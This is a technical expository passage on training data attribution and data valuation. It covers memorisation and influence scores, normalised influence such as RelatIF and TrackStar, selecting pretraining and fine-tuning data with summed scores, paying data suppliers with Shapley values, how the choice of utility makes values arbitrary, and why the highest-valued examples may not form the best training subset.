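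Suppose a training example raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.9 for one query in a test set of 10,000 and doesn't affect the others. That increase of 0.5 on one query raises accuracy on the whole test set by only 0.5/10,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

An effect on accuracy this small is also nearly impossible to measure. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained the same network 100 times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points. A difference of 0.005 points would therefore reach two standard errors only after about 25,000 runs with the example and 25,000 without it. Eight runs of each kind would be enough to measure the effect on the query itself.

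Feldman and Zhang were looking for training images with concentrated effects. They started from a theory that photograph collections contain many rare kinds of image, each with only one or a few examples in the training data, and that a network can do well on a rare kind only by memorising the labels of those examples. They define memorisation of a training image as how much including it in the training set raises the chance that the network labels it correctly. Its influence on a test image is how much including it raises the chance that the network labels the test image correctly.

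Leaving out each training image in turn would have taken millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. By their error bound, such estimates are typically off by at most about 0.035. They then kept every same-class pair of a training image and a test image where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They did the same for MNIST's handwritten digits and, with 2,000 networks, for ImageNet.

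| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

To check the estimates, they removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. On the other 9,112 test images, accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points.

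These training images are valuable as a group, but removing them makes almost no difference on average for nine out of ten test images. Someone who knew only the group's value might still cite them to explain any correct prediction. Each image can be decisive for one or two test images but has a tiny value for the whole model, because an influence of 0.15 on one test image adds only 0.0015 percentage points to accuracy.

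Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and the weaker pairs, over 80% of the total, usually still looked very similar. As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also tried keeping the features of a network trained on all the data and retraining only its last layer. The number of CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation score above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38, and most of the 457 high-influence pairs that remained showed no visual similarity. The features had already been learned from the memorised images, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training didn't remove its effect. For the same reason, explanations that use only the last layer, which are common because they take little compute, can miss decisive examples.

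### Flipping one prediction by removing training images

More than 90% of the CIFAR-100 test images don't appear in any of these pairs, but their predictions may still depend on a small group of training images. Ilyas and colleagues measured the size of such groups for CIFAR-10. They define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify it on average.

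Trying every set is impossible, so they used the test image's datamodel to choose candidates. They removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on up to 1,280, and trained 20 networks after each removal. From the resulting margins they estimated how many removals would flip the prediction, and added 20% to be safe. Removing the estimated set and retraining flipped the prediction for more than 90% of the 300 test images they studied. A smaller set may also work, so these sizes are upper bounds.

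For a fifth of the test images, removing a set of fewer than 40 training images was enough to flip the prediction. For about half, a set of 250 or fewer was enough, which is 0.5% of the training set (the paper's introduction gives a figure of under 200 for half of the images). Each test image had its own set. Removing training data at random has a much smaller effect. When networks were trained without a random half of CIFAR-10, or 25,000 images, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 93.0% to 89.6%.

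Ilyas and colleagues repeated the search, this time choosing the images by similarity in the network's internal features, by influence functions for the last layer, by TracIn (which adds up products of gradients saved during training) or at random from the query's class. The best of these methods needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions, about 15 times as many as datamodels needed. Most of them also produce a separate list for each query, so having a separate list is not enough if its scores are poor.

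The comparison doesn't include a ranking by whole-model value, which would remove the same images for every query. Such a ranking could match the datamodels only if the same 250 images supported half of all predictions, so that removing them cut accuracy roughly in half. This is implausible for a training set with 5,000 images per class.

Even when a prediction depends on 250 training images, the leave-one-out effect of each image can be close to zero. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest set of training points whose removal would flip a prediction, using influence functions to approximate the effect of removing a group. It suggests that such sets could help people contest a decision.

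### Examples that top the list for every query

A prediction-specific score avoids averaging over queries, but its ranking can still mostly reflect how much each example affects the whole model. Under the influence function, an example the model fits badly can rank first for queries it has little to do with, because its large gradient usually means a large shift in the parameters, which changes the loss on many queries.

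Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. The table shows how many different training images ranked as most helpful for at least one test image, and the average probability the model gave to those training images' labels. The last two rows use the corrected scores they propose.

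| Score | MNIST: different top images | MNIST: probability of their labels | CIFAR-10: different top images | CIFAR-10: probability of their labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 2,704 | 0.17 | 2,279 | 0.43 |
| θ-relative influence | 8,582 | 0.93 | 8,264 | 0.92 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 8,776 | 0.94 | 8,336 | 0.93 |

The MNIST images that the plain influence function ranked highest were mostly ones the model got wrong. The same thing happened with a network that guesses the language of a surname. It correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian, but the most influential training examples were Russian names that it mistook for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Nasikan". The corrected score returned names like "Gasyukov" and "Haryukov". Barshan and colleagues think the plain list may suit a developer debugging the model but would not give an ordinary user much confidence in the prediction.

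RelatIF, their name for the corrected scores, divides an example's influence on the query by a measure of its effect on the whole model. With $I_{v,i} = g_v^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$ for the influence of example $i$ on query $v$, the two versions are

$$\theta\text{-relative:}\ \ \frac{I_{v,i}}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}, \qquad\qquad \ell\text{-relative:}\ \ \frac{I_{v,i}}{\sqrt{I_{i,i}}}.$$

Ranking training examples by the size of their θ-relative influence shows which could change the query's loss most if the model as a whole may change only a little. Changing the weight of example $i$ by $\epsilon$ moves the parameters by about $|\epsilon|\,\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$ and changes the query's loss by about $|\epsilon I_{v,i}|$. If the parameters may move by at most $\delta$, then $|\epsilon|$ can be at most $\delta/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, and the largest possible change in the query's loss is $\delta\,|I_{v,i}|/\lVert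 H^{-1}g_i\rVert$. Since $\delta$ is the same for all examples, it doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on $|I_{v,i}|/\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$, the size of the θ-relative influence.

The ℓ-relative version limits the average squared change in loss instead, taken over the training inputs with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. This average is about $\epsilon^2 I_{i,i}$, where $I_{i,i}$ is the example's influence on its own loss, and the same steps put $\sqrt{I_{i,i}}$ in the denominator. (The derivation applies to models that output probabilities, and replaces $H$ with the closely related Fisher information matrix.)

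In the table of effects, ℓ-relative influence is an entry divided by the root mean square of its row. Suppose an outlier changes the loss on every query by 10 units. Its root mean square is 10, so its normalised score is 1 for every query. Another example changes the loss by 8 units on the query being explained and on similar queries, which together make up 1% of the total, and has no effect on the rest. Its root mean square is 0.8, so its normalised score for this query is 10, which moves it ahead of the outlier.

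### What normalising gives up

In this illustration, deleting the outlier would still change the query's loss by 10, while deleting the other example would change it by only 8. Someone who asks what would have happened without a given example should therefore prefer the plain ranking. The normalised score instead compares weight changes that affect the model equally. If one example's gradient points in the same direction as another's but is a hundred times smaller, its weight has to change a hundred times as much to move the parameters equally far, which is more like adding a hundred copies of the example than deleting it.

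For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues found the training images ranked highest by plain, θ-relative and ℓ-relative influence, then retrained the logistic regression without each one. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 for plain influence, 0.0084 for θ-relative and 0.0086 for ℓ-relative. The standard errors are 0.0023 to 0.0028, so the true difference between the scores could be zero. Removing the image chosen by plain influence moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing one chosen by either relative score. In this experiment, the images chosen by the relative scores had perhaps a fifth less effect on the test digit and much less effect on the rest of the model.

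RelatIF's drawback is greater when the right explanation consists of examples the model fits badly. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) added rules to a set of text messages labelled as spam or not, such as that every French message is spam. After checking that the model had learned a rule, they counted how many of the training messages offered as an explanation fell under it, including those whose labels broke it. The share was 76% to 82% for plain influence, depending on the length of the list, and only 20% to 30% for RelatIF. They attribute this to the high losses of messages covered by a rule, especially those that break it, which lead RelatIF to leave them out. Their measure shows whether a list reveals the rule, not whether removing the listed messages would change the prediction. But a user who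 wants to know why a French message counts as spam needs to see other French messages.

One argument for normalising comes from a criticism, reported by Deng and colleagues, that influence functions give low scores to training examples the model predicts confidently, because their loss is low. A network that has memorised an unusual image predicts its label confidently and has almost no gradient left for it, even if removing the image would flip a prediction. Dividing by the size of the effect lets such an image rank highly again. For networks that fit their training data closely, plain influence may therefore already be a poor guide to what deleting an example would do, which weakens the objection to normalising it.

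### Normalised scores for language models

Long documents make the problem worse for language models, because a document's gradient sums contributions from all its tokens. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built TrackStar to search all 365 million passages on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar corrects each gradient for curvature, scales it to length 1 and takes the dot product with the query's gradient. They note that this scaling is equivalent to ℓ-relative influence.

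Retraining such a model to check the scores was not feasible. Chang and colleagues instead trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the queried fact increased. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. Without scaling, the average increase was 0.04%, and long, irrelevant passages often ranked highest. With scaling, it was 1.95%. The full method, which also reduces the weight of gradient components common to all the queries, reached 2.11%.

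The argument about deletion implies that scaling should have lowered this figure, because scaling passes over passages with large effects on the whole model. Chang and colleagues also find the improvement somewhat surprising and conclude that scaling removes noise. The result shows that normalised scores can be better at finding passages that affect the query, at least when the effect is measured after one extra training step. The test doesn't measure what would have happened if a passage had been missing from the start. It would also favour scaling if the optimiser capped the size of a single update, because a passage with a huge gradient would then lose its advantage.

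Some noise remains after scaling. For the correct completion that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage was an announcement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, was better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on those passages raised the probability of the correct completion by only 0.83%. Readers more easily accept a passage as an explanation if it states the answer, but the model's prediction may depend more on other text.

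Scaling also does not show what two gradients have in common when they point the same way. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text. After correcting for noise, they found a cosine similarity of about 0.4 between gradients for different benchmarks in the same format, but close to zero between gradients for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format. The pattern held across several model families and throughout training.

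A fine-tuning example may therefore top a normalised list because it taught the model to answer with a letter, not because it taught anything about the subject. That can still be a real effect, and Kim and colleagues accept that examples in the right format often improve benchmark scores. But it doesn't support what a reader would probably conclude from the list, that the model learned the answer from that example.

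The choice of correction also affects which examples an explanation contains. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Four used gradients: one raw, one scaled to length 1, one adjusted for the optimiser and one adjusted for curvature. Methods that draw on the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed only moderately when ranking the full training data. Anyone who presents examples chosen by a gradient method should say which correction, if any, it used.

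### What a value does say about one prediction

A training example's whole-model value is its expected effect on a query picked at random from the evaluation set. That makes it a reasonable first guess for a query nobody has looked at yet, and a better one if the evaluation set contains only similar queries, such as those of the same class. The value also sets a minimum on how many queries the example affects. If the output is the chance of a correct answer, no effect can exceed 1 in size, so an example with a value of −0.02 must harm at least 2% of the queries, though we can't tell which ones from the value alone.

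Whole-model values are enough for finding wrong labels, since a person checking labels needs one list for the whole dataset. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, reports that the first fifth of its ranking of CIFAR-10 training images contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, compared with less than half for the two other methods tested. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) rank training examples for the same purpose by adding up the absolute values of their scores for single predictions over all test images. Because absolute values drop the sign, this total also rises for correctly labelled examples that help many predictions, so a person still has to check the labels.

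When a model gets a query wrong, its lowest-valued training examples are a sensible place to start looking for the cause, as long as someone then checks their effect on that query. This search can fail because a valuable example with a correct label can also cause a mistake. In the running example, $b$ ties for the highest value but causes the classifier to mislabel a query at position 1.9.

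## Why scores for single predictions can give wrong data values

Someone who judged $b$ only by the query at position 1.9 would want to delete it, despite its high value for the other two queries. A score for one prediction is a poor measure of an example's overall value until it is combined with scores for other queries, and the combined score depends on which queries are included and how they are weighted.

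The sound way to do this is to choose queries that represent the model's intended use, weight each query by its share $q_v$ of that use, and add up the weighted scores:

$$\phi_i(U) = \sum_v q_v\,\phi_i(u_v), \qquad U(S) = \sum_v q_v\,u_v(S).$$

Because semivalues are linear, the sum is exactly the example's value for performance in that use.

### Choosing pretraining text with summed scores

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, used summed scores to choose pretraining text for language models. Their candidates were about 217 million passages of 1,024 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. For each sample question from a target task, they used TRAK to estimate a datamodel of the loss. They then averaged the weights over the questions and kept the passages with the lowest averages, which were predicted to reduce the loss most. Computing gradients for a full-size model would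 have taken too much compute, so they used four models with 125 million parameters each. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the selected text.

DsDm first selected text for one task at a time and trained 125-million-parameter models on it. The tasks included LAMBADA (completing a passage), SQuAD (answering questions about Wikipedia excerpts) and Jeopardy (trivia). On every task, these models did at least as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with ten times the compute. Two standard methods that select text resembling the target task didn't reliably beat random selection. Some passages that DsDm chose looked like nonsense, and some that it ranked lowest contained questions and answers.

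To train a general model, Engstrom and colleagues used an equal mix of LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy as their queries and tested the results on 15 other benchmarks. The average accuracy matched that of a larger model trained on random text with twice the compute. None of the three rival methods, two based on similarity to "high quality" text and one that removes near-duplicates, did better than random selection. Averaging their results by type of benchmark shows where the gain came from:

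| Benchmarks (three of each type) | DsDm, 1.3 billion parameters | Random text, 1.3 billion | Random text, 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 33.0% | 27.1% | 29.3% |
| World knowledge | 34.3% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 60.5% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| All 15 | 38.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% |

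The entire gain over the same amount of random text came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the types closest to SQuAD and Jeopardy. The other three types together lost slightly. So the selected passages were valuable for a particular mix of queries, and a developer who cared mostly about commonsense reasoning would have gained nothing from them. Engstrom and colleagues also tried different target tasks with 760-million-parameter models. Selecting for LAMBADA alone led to worse results on world knowledge than random selection, while selecting for all three tasks gave the best overall accuracy.

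Later comparisons were less favourable to this kind of selection. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that a classifier for educational quality, which doesn't estimate effects on any query, chose better pretraining text than any attribution method tested, at both stages of pretraining it examined. The second-best method trains on one example at a time and measures how performance on a reference task changes. *DATE-LM* treats this method as an upper bound for methods that only approximate that effect, so better approximations alone would probably not have matched the classifier. A better reference task might have helped, as *DATE-LM* predicts.

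This research has changed practice little. Most large pretraining projects still filter their text once, before training begins, according to *OPUS* (2026), which cites the educational collection FineWeb-Edu as an example. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) attributes the limited use of influence functions at this scale to the computation they require, and warns that relying on them too heavily can make the data less diverse.

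### How values change with the queries

The table shows how much the Data Shapley values for accuracy change in the three-example classifier under three mixes of queries. The model, the training data and the scores for single queries stay the same throughout.

| Queries | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ equally | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 90% $v_1$, 10% $v_2$ | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
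| $v_1$, $v_2$ and the query at 1.9 equally | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Each row is correct for a model that gets that row's mix of queries. But values computed with the first mix rank $b$ joint first, which would be badly wrong for users who nearly always ask $v_1$, because $b$ slightly harms them.

Values may be more stable for large sources of data that are valued for similar purposes. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) computed Shapley values for nine sources of human-preference-style data, which developers use to teach a language model which of two responses is better. They scored the resulting responses with three reward models, which are models that rate responses. Sources with a large positive value under one reward model tended to keep a positive value under the others, though two sources, ShareGPT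 and UltraChat, stood out from the rest under only one of them. All three reward models rated responses to the same prompts, so the result shows some stability when the reward model changes but doesn't test what happens when the prompts cover something else.

### Queries with larger scores

Even a well-chosen set of queries can give poor values if the scores for some queries are on a larger scale than the scores for others. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, studied this problem in fine-tuning, which here means training an existing language model further on examples of instructions and answers. They wanted to improve Llama-3-8B in coding, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and instruction following, and took 50 queries from each of seven benchmarks. They started with LESS, which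 scores a training example for a query by how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. LESS averages these scores over each benchmark's queries, gives each example the highest of its averages, and selects the examples with the highest values.

With 5% of the training data, LESS did slightly better than random selection, but with 10% or 15% it did worse. Although every benchmark had the same number of queries, scores were much higher on average for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than for BBH, a test of logic. Scores also varied widely within each benchmark. As a result, more of the selected examples appeared most helpful for MMLU than for any other benchmark. Yet with 10% or 15% of the data, the model did slightly worse on MMLU than it did after training on random examples.

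The cause is only partly clear. MMLU has the shortest answers, and across six of the seven benchmarks, shorter answers went with higher average scores (a correlation of −0.77). IFEval, which tests instruction following, didn't fit the pattern, and the correlation for individual queries was only −0.08. Whatever the cause, a large score evidently didn't mean that the example was very useful for training.

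Their remedy, BIDS, first normalises each column of the table of effects. With $A_{ij}$ for the score of example $i$ on query $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for the mean and standard deviation of that column, the new score is

$$A^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose one training example scores 0.010 on a first query and 0 on a second, while another scores 0 and 0.004. By their sums, the first example is better. If the standard deviations of the two columns are 0.010 and 0.001, dividing by them turns the sums into 1 and 4, which reverses the order. (Subtracting the column means shifts both sums equally.)

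For a summed score, normalising therefore gives query $j$ a weight of $1/\sigma_j$. This is reasonable when differences in scale come from the scoring method. It would be a mistake if the scores accurately measured effects on a loss the developer wanted to minimise, because the choice of data would then matter most for the queries with the widest spread.

After normalising, BIDS adds examples one at a time, each time picking the one whose score on some query exceeds the average of the examples already selected by the largest margin. This second step deals with redundancy in the selected set, which normalising can't address. The average results over the seven benchmarks were:

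| Selection rule | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Highest sum over queries | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Highest benchmark average (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Highest score on any query | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| The same, after normalising | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

The plain sum, which looks most like a whole-model value, did worse than random selection at 10% and 15%. With another model, Mistral-7B, it did worse at all three sizes. LESS scores are similarities between gradients, not the marginal effects of the examples on benchmark accuracy, so linearity doesn't make their sum a measure of those effects.

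BIDS had the best average in every column, but much of its lead over random selection comes from IFEval. At 15%, it averages 50.0 on the other six benchmarks, compared with 50.3 for random selection. Dai and colleagues note that IFEval results vary a lot between runs, and report the median of three runs. The benefit of normalising depends less on IFEval. Normalising alone raised the average at all three sizes with both models, and for Llama-3-8B most of that gain came from the other six benchmarks.

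A small sample of queries can also miss an example's effect entirely. If an example matters to only one in a thousand of the queries a benchmark could contain, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including none of those queries, and the example then appears worthless for that benchmark. Weighting and normalising the scores can't correct this, because no query in the sample shows the effect.

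Summed scores have also had modest success in finding examples to remove. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used them to drop harmful examples from a reward model's training data. Leaving out the lowest-ranked 10% gave the largest gain in accuracy, 1.5% over training on all the data. A simpler score that ignores curvature was better at finding the most helpful examples. Removing the top 30% by that score lowered accuracy to chance, compared with roughly 56% when influence functions chose the examples.

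### Paying per answer and paying for the whole model

The weights also determine whether paying data suppliers for each answer gives the same result as paying them for the whole model. Suppose a service earns one cent per answer and pays it all to the owners of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Users ask $v_1$ 900 times and $v_2$ 100 times. With Data Shapley scores, the owner of $a$ earns 5/6 of a cent for each answer to $v_1$, or 750 cents, and the owner of $c$ earns 300. The owner of $b$ earns 100 cents from $v_2$ but owes 150 for $v_1$, for a net of −50. These amounts total 1,000 cents, which is what the service earned.

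Computing Data Shapley once, for the utility $900\,u_{v_1} + 100\,u_{v_2}$, gives the same payments. But if the service had valued the data on a test set containing each query once, it would have paid the owners of $a$ and $b$ about 417 cents each and the owner of $c$ about 167 cents. Most of the money paid to $b$'s owner would have come from answers that $b$ did not improve.

For outputs other than right or wrong, the prices need more care. If answer $v$ earns a fee $f_v$ and each owner gets a share in proportion to their score, then example $i$ earns

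$$f_v\,\frac{\phi_i(u_v)}{u_v(D) - u_v(\varnothing)}.$$

The matching whole-model utility weights each $u_v$ by $f_v$ divided by the same denominator, not by $f_v$ alone. The difference matters for a music service that uses the log-likelihood of each generated track. A track's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so the training data will usually change it more for a long track than for a short one. Adding the raw scores would make most of the payments depend on the long tracks, even if every track sold for the same price. The formula is undefined when the denominator is zero, as it is for a wrong answer in the running example.

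Few suppliers would agree to pay for having supplied a harmful record, so a service would probably count negative scores as zero and rescale the rest. The two ways of paying then no longer give the same amounts. The owners of $a$, $b$ and $c$ get 643, 100 and 257 cents if the service applies this rule to each answer separately, but 714, 0 and 286 cents if it applies the rule once to the whole-model values. The owner of $b$ would rather be paid per answer, because a negative score on one query then can't reduce the earnings from another.

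Leave-one-out effects are also linear, so paying per answer gives the same result as paying for the whole model if both use the same weights. But the effects may not add up to the money available. They can all be 0, as with the two patients with identical records, or they can add up to too much. If an answer requires all four of its documents, each document has an effect of 1, so the service owes four cents for an answer that earned one cent. Rescaling can shrink a total that is too large, but it can't divide the money when every effect is 0.

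### Equally defensible utilities that give different values

After choosing the queries and weights, an analyst still has to make choices about the utility. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied three such choices, each with several defensible options. Each choice can considerably change the values of the training data without changing the model trained on all the data. Two of them can matter even when there is only one query.

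Ordinary least squares with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so an analyst computing Data Shapley values must decide how to handle subsets smaller than that. They might switch to another form of regression or treat the model as untrained on those subsets. OpenDataVal, a data valuation package, ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default.

This choice also affects scores for one query, and can change them even when the whole-model values stay the same. Suppose that in the running example, a classifier with a single training example counts as untrained and gets a utility of 0. The Data Shapley scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for $v_1$ change from 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3 to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so $b$ goes from harmful to helpful. Their values for accuracy don't change, because all three single-example classifiers have an accuracy of 1/2 and lowering them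 equally favours none of the examples.

**How to scale the performance measure.** Mean squared error and its square root always rank two models the same way, but using one instead of the other can change how credit is divided. For one query, these measures are the squared error and the absolute error. Suppose the absolute error is 10 with no data or with $y$ alone, 5 with $x$ alone, and 0 with both. Data Shapley gives $y$ 25% of the credit for reducing the absolute error but only 12.5% for reducing the squared error. The scale doesn't matter when a single query has only two possible outputs, such as right and wrong, because any rescaling that keeps their order multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. It can matter when the utility is accuracy over many queries, which can take more than two values.

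**How to weigh different errors.** Missing a disease causes a different harm from raising a false alarm. Diehl and Wilson weigh these errors using net benefit, which is the true positive rate minus $r$ times the false positive rate, where $r = p_t/(1-p_t)$ and the analyst chooses $p_t$. For one query with a known true class, only one kind of error is possible, so changing $r$ either multiplies all the scores by the same number or leaves them unchanged. Everyone's share stays the same in both cases.

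With more queries, $r$ weights the negative ones. In the running example, with class 1 as positive, the values are $5r/6$ for $a$, $1 - r/6$ for $b$ and $r/3$ for $c$. At $p_t = 0.5$, $r$ is 1, and $a$ and $b$ each get 42% of the total. At $p_t = 0.6$, $r$ is 1.5, and $a$ gets 50% while $b$ gets 30%.

Diehl and Wilson tested each choice on real datasets, varying $p_t$ over this range and treating subsets of up to a tenth of the data as untrained. On a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of small subsets moved the median record's Data Shapley payment by about five times the average payment, and some records' payments by up to 15 times the average. Across all the datasets and choices, a filter that drops the lowest-valued tenth could keep or remove between 2% and 5% of the records, depending on the utility.

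Data Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Data Shapley rankings when the treatment of small subsets changed, because Data Banzhaf gives those subsets little weight. They were about as unstable as Data Shapley rankings under the other two choices. Leave-one-out avoids the small-subset problem. It ranks examples by how well the model does without each one, so its ranking doesn't change if the performance measure is rescaled in a way that keeps the order of models. Rescaling can still change the sizes of the effects and any payments based on them, and the relative weight given to different errors still matters.

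An analyst who wants to favour a supplier can exploit this freedom with little extra computing, because most of it goes into training and evaluating models on subsets, and the same results can often be reused for many candidate utilities. For net benefit, a supplier's total value is linear in $r$, so the analyst only needs to check the two ends of the permitted range. Even an honest analyst has no obvious way to pick the right utility. Agreeing on it with the suppliers before anyone computes the values would at least prevent the analyst from choosing it for its results.

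### Contributors who inflate their own scores

Suppliers can also manipulate values by changing the data they submit. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a scheme that pays a fixed amount to the owners of the most influential training examples for each query. In one of the attacks tested, a supplier could raise their payment to between 185% and 643% of its original level by making small changes to real data. The attack works because many attribution methods tend to rate outliers as influential. Since the scheme makes a fixed number of payments, the extra money comes from other suppliers.

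Such a scheme rewards an example for ranking above others, whether or not the model has improved. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (ICML 2026) found a similar problem when several participants train a shared model without revealing their data to each other. One participant could substantially increase its measured contribution by adding small amounts of synthetic data, while the model's accuracy stayed almost the same. The attack also changed the relative scores of the honest participants and worked against several methods that score participants by their marginal effect on performance.

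Data can therefore influence a model's outputs without being useful, so a high score alone is weak grounds for a large payment. A buyer can test a supplier's contribution by retraining without that supplier's data and comparing the two models on new queries, weighted by use. This takes one training run per supplier, or several if results vary between runs. The test can identify a supplier whose data scores highly but doesn't improve the model, although an honest supplier whose records duplicate someone else's would also fail.

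## Why the highest-valued examples may not form the best training set

Duplicate records also cause trouble for a buyer who can afford only part of the data. The buyer wants the subset $S$ of $k$ examples with the highest utility $U(S)$, and finding it is called data selection. Trying every subset is infeasible, because there are about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 examples out of 200, and each would require training a separate model. The usual shortcut is to compute every example's whole-model value once and keep the $k$ examples with the highest values.

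Choosing the $k$ highest-valued examples gives the subset of size $k$ with the largest sum of values. This method relies on the premise, stated in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, that a subset's utility rises with the sum of its members' values. The premise can be false even when every value is exact. A value averages what an example adds to many subsets, but someone choosing a training set needs to know what it adds to the examples already chosen.

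Picking the highest-valued examples works in the three-example classifier, where Data Shapley ranks $a$ and $b$ tied for first and together they label both queries correctly. It can fail when some of the data overlap.

### Three clients with equal values

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* gives an example with three clients who supply training data. Queries are split equally among types A, B and C, and the model answers a type correctly only if it has trained on data for that type. Clients 1 and 2 each hold data for A and B, and client 3 holds data for C. Training on data from clients 1 and 2 gives an accuracy of 2/3, while training on data from clients 1 and 3 gives an accuracy of 1.

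All three clients have a Data Shapley value of 1/3. Client 3 always adds 1/3. Clients 1 and 2 are identical copies, so they split the 2/3 credit for A and B equally. The values of any two clients therefore sum to 2/3. A buyer who breaks the tie at random gets an average accuracy of 8/9, the same as picking two clients at random.

The table of effects contains the information that the values lack:

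| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Client 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Client 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Clients 1 and 2 have identical rows, and neither helps with C. The row means hide this.

With a slightly different mix of queries, picking the highest-valued clients does worse than picking at random. If A and B each make up 35% of the queries and C makes up 30%, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.35 and client 3 has a value of 0.30. Picking clients 1 and 2 gives an accuracy of 0.70, while a random pair averages 0.90.

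Changing the semivalue weights can improve the selection at one size and worsen it at another. With equal shares of A, B and C, the leave-one-out effects for clients 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1/3, so client 3 ranks first. The top two clients then form a best pair, but client 3 is the worst choice for a buyer who can afford only one. Beta(4,1), which favours small subsets, gives the clients values of 0.53, 0.53 and 0.33. Its top-ranked client is a best single choice, but its top two form the worst pair.

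The best order is client 1, then client 3, then client 2, or the same with clients 1 and 2 swapped. Clients 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom gives them equal scores. Client 3 can score above both, below both or equal to both, but not between them, so a semivalue can produce the best order only through a lucky tie-break when all three scores are equal. Equal scores are reasonable for paying the two clients, but a buyer who already has one of them has little use for the other.

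Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, drop symmetry for this reason. They look for the order of examples with the highest average utility over all selection sizes, and define an example's value by its place in that order. Finding the exact order requires checking all $2^n$ subsets, so they could do it only for small problems. On eight such datasets, the best existing method fell 8% to 24% short of the optimal order, and for one dataset that method was random selection.

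### Why values alone cannot identify the better subset

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that even a more sophisticated rule than adding up the values can offer no guarantee without some assumption about the utility.

Suppose an analyst knows only the $n$ Data Shapley values and must decide whether subset $S_1$ is at least as useful as $S_2$ or less useful. The analyst may use any rule, including one that tosses coins. The theorem considers two probabilities:

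- the rule's lowest chance of a right answer over all utilities for which $S_1$ is at least as useful
- its lowest chance over all utilities for which $S_1$ is less useful.

These two numbers add up to at most 1. Ignoring the values and tossing a fair coin gives 1/2 for each, so their sum reaches that maximum.

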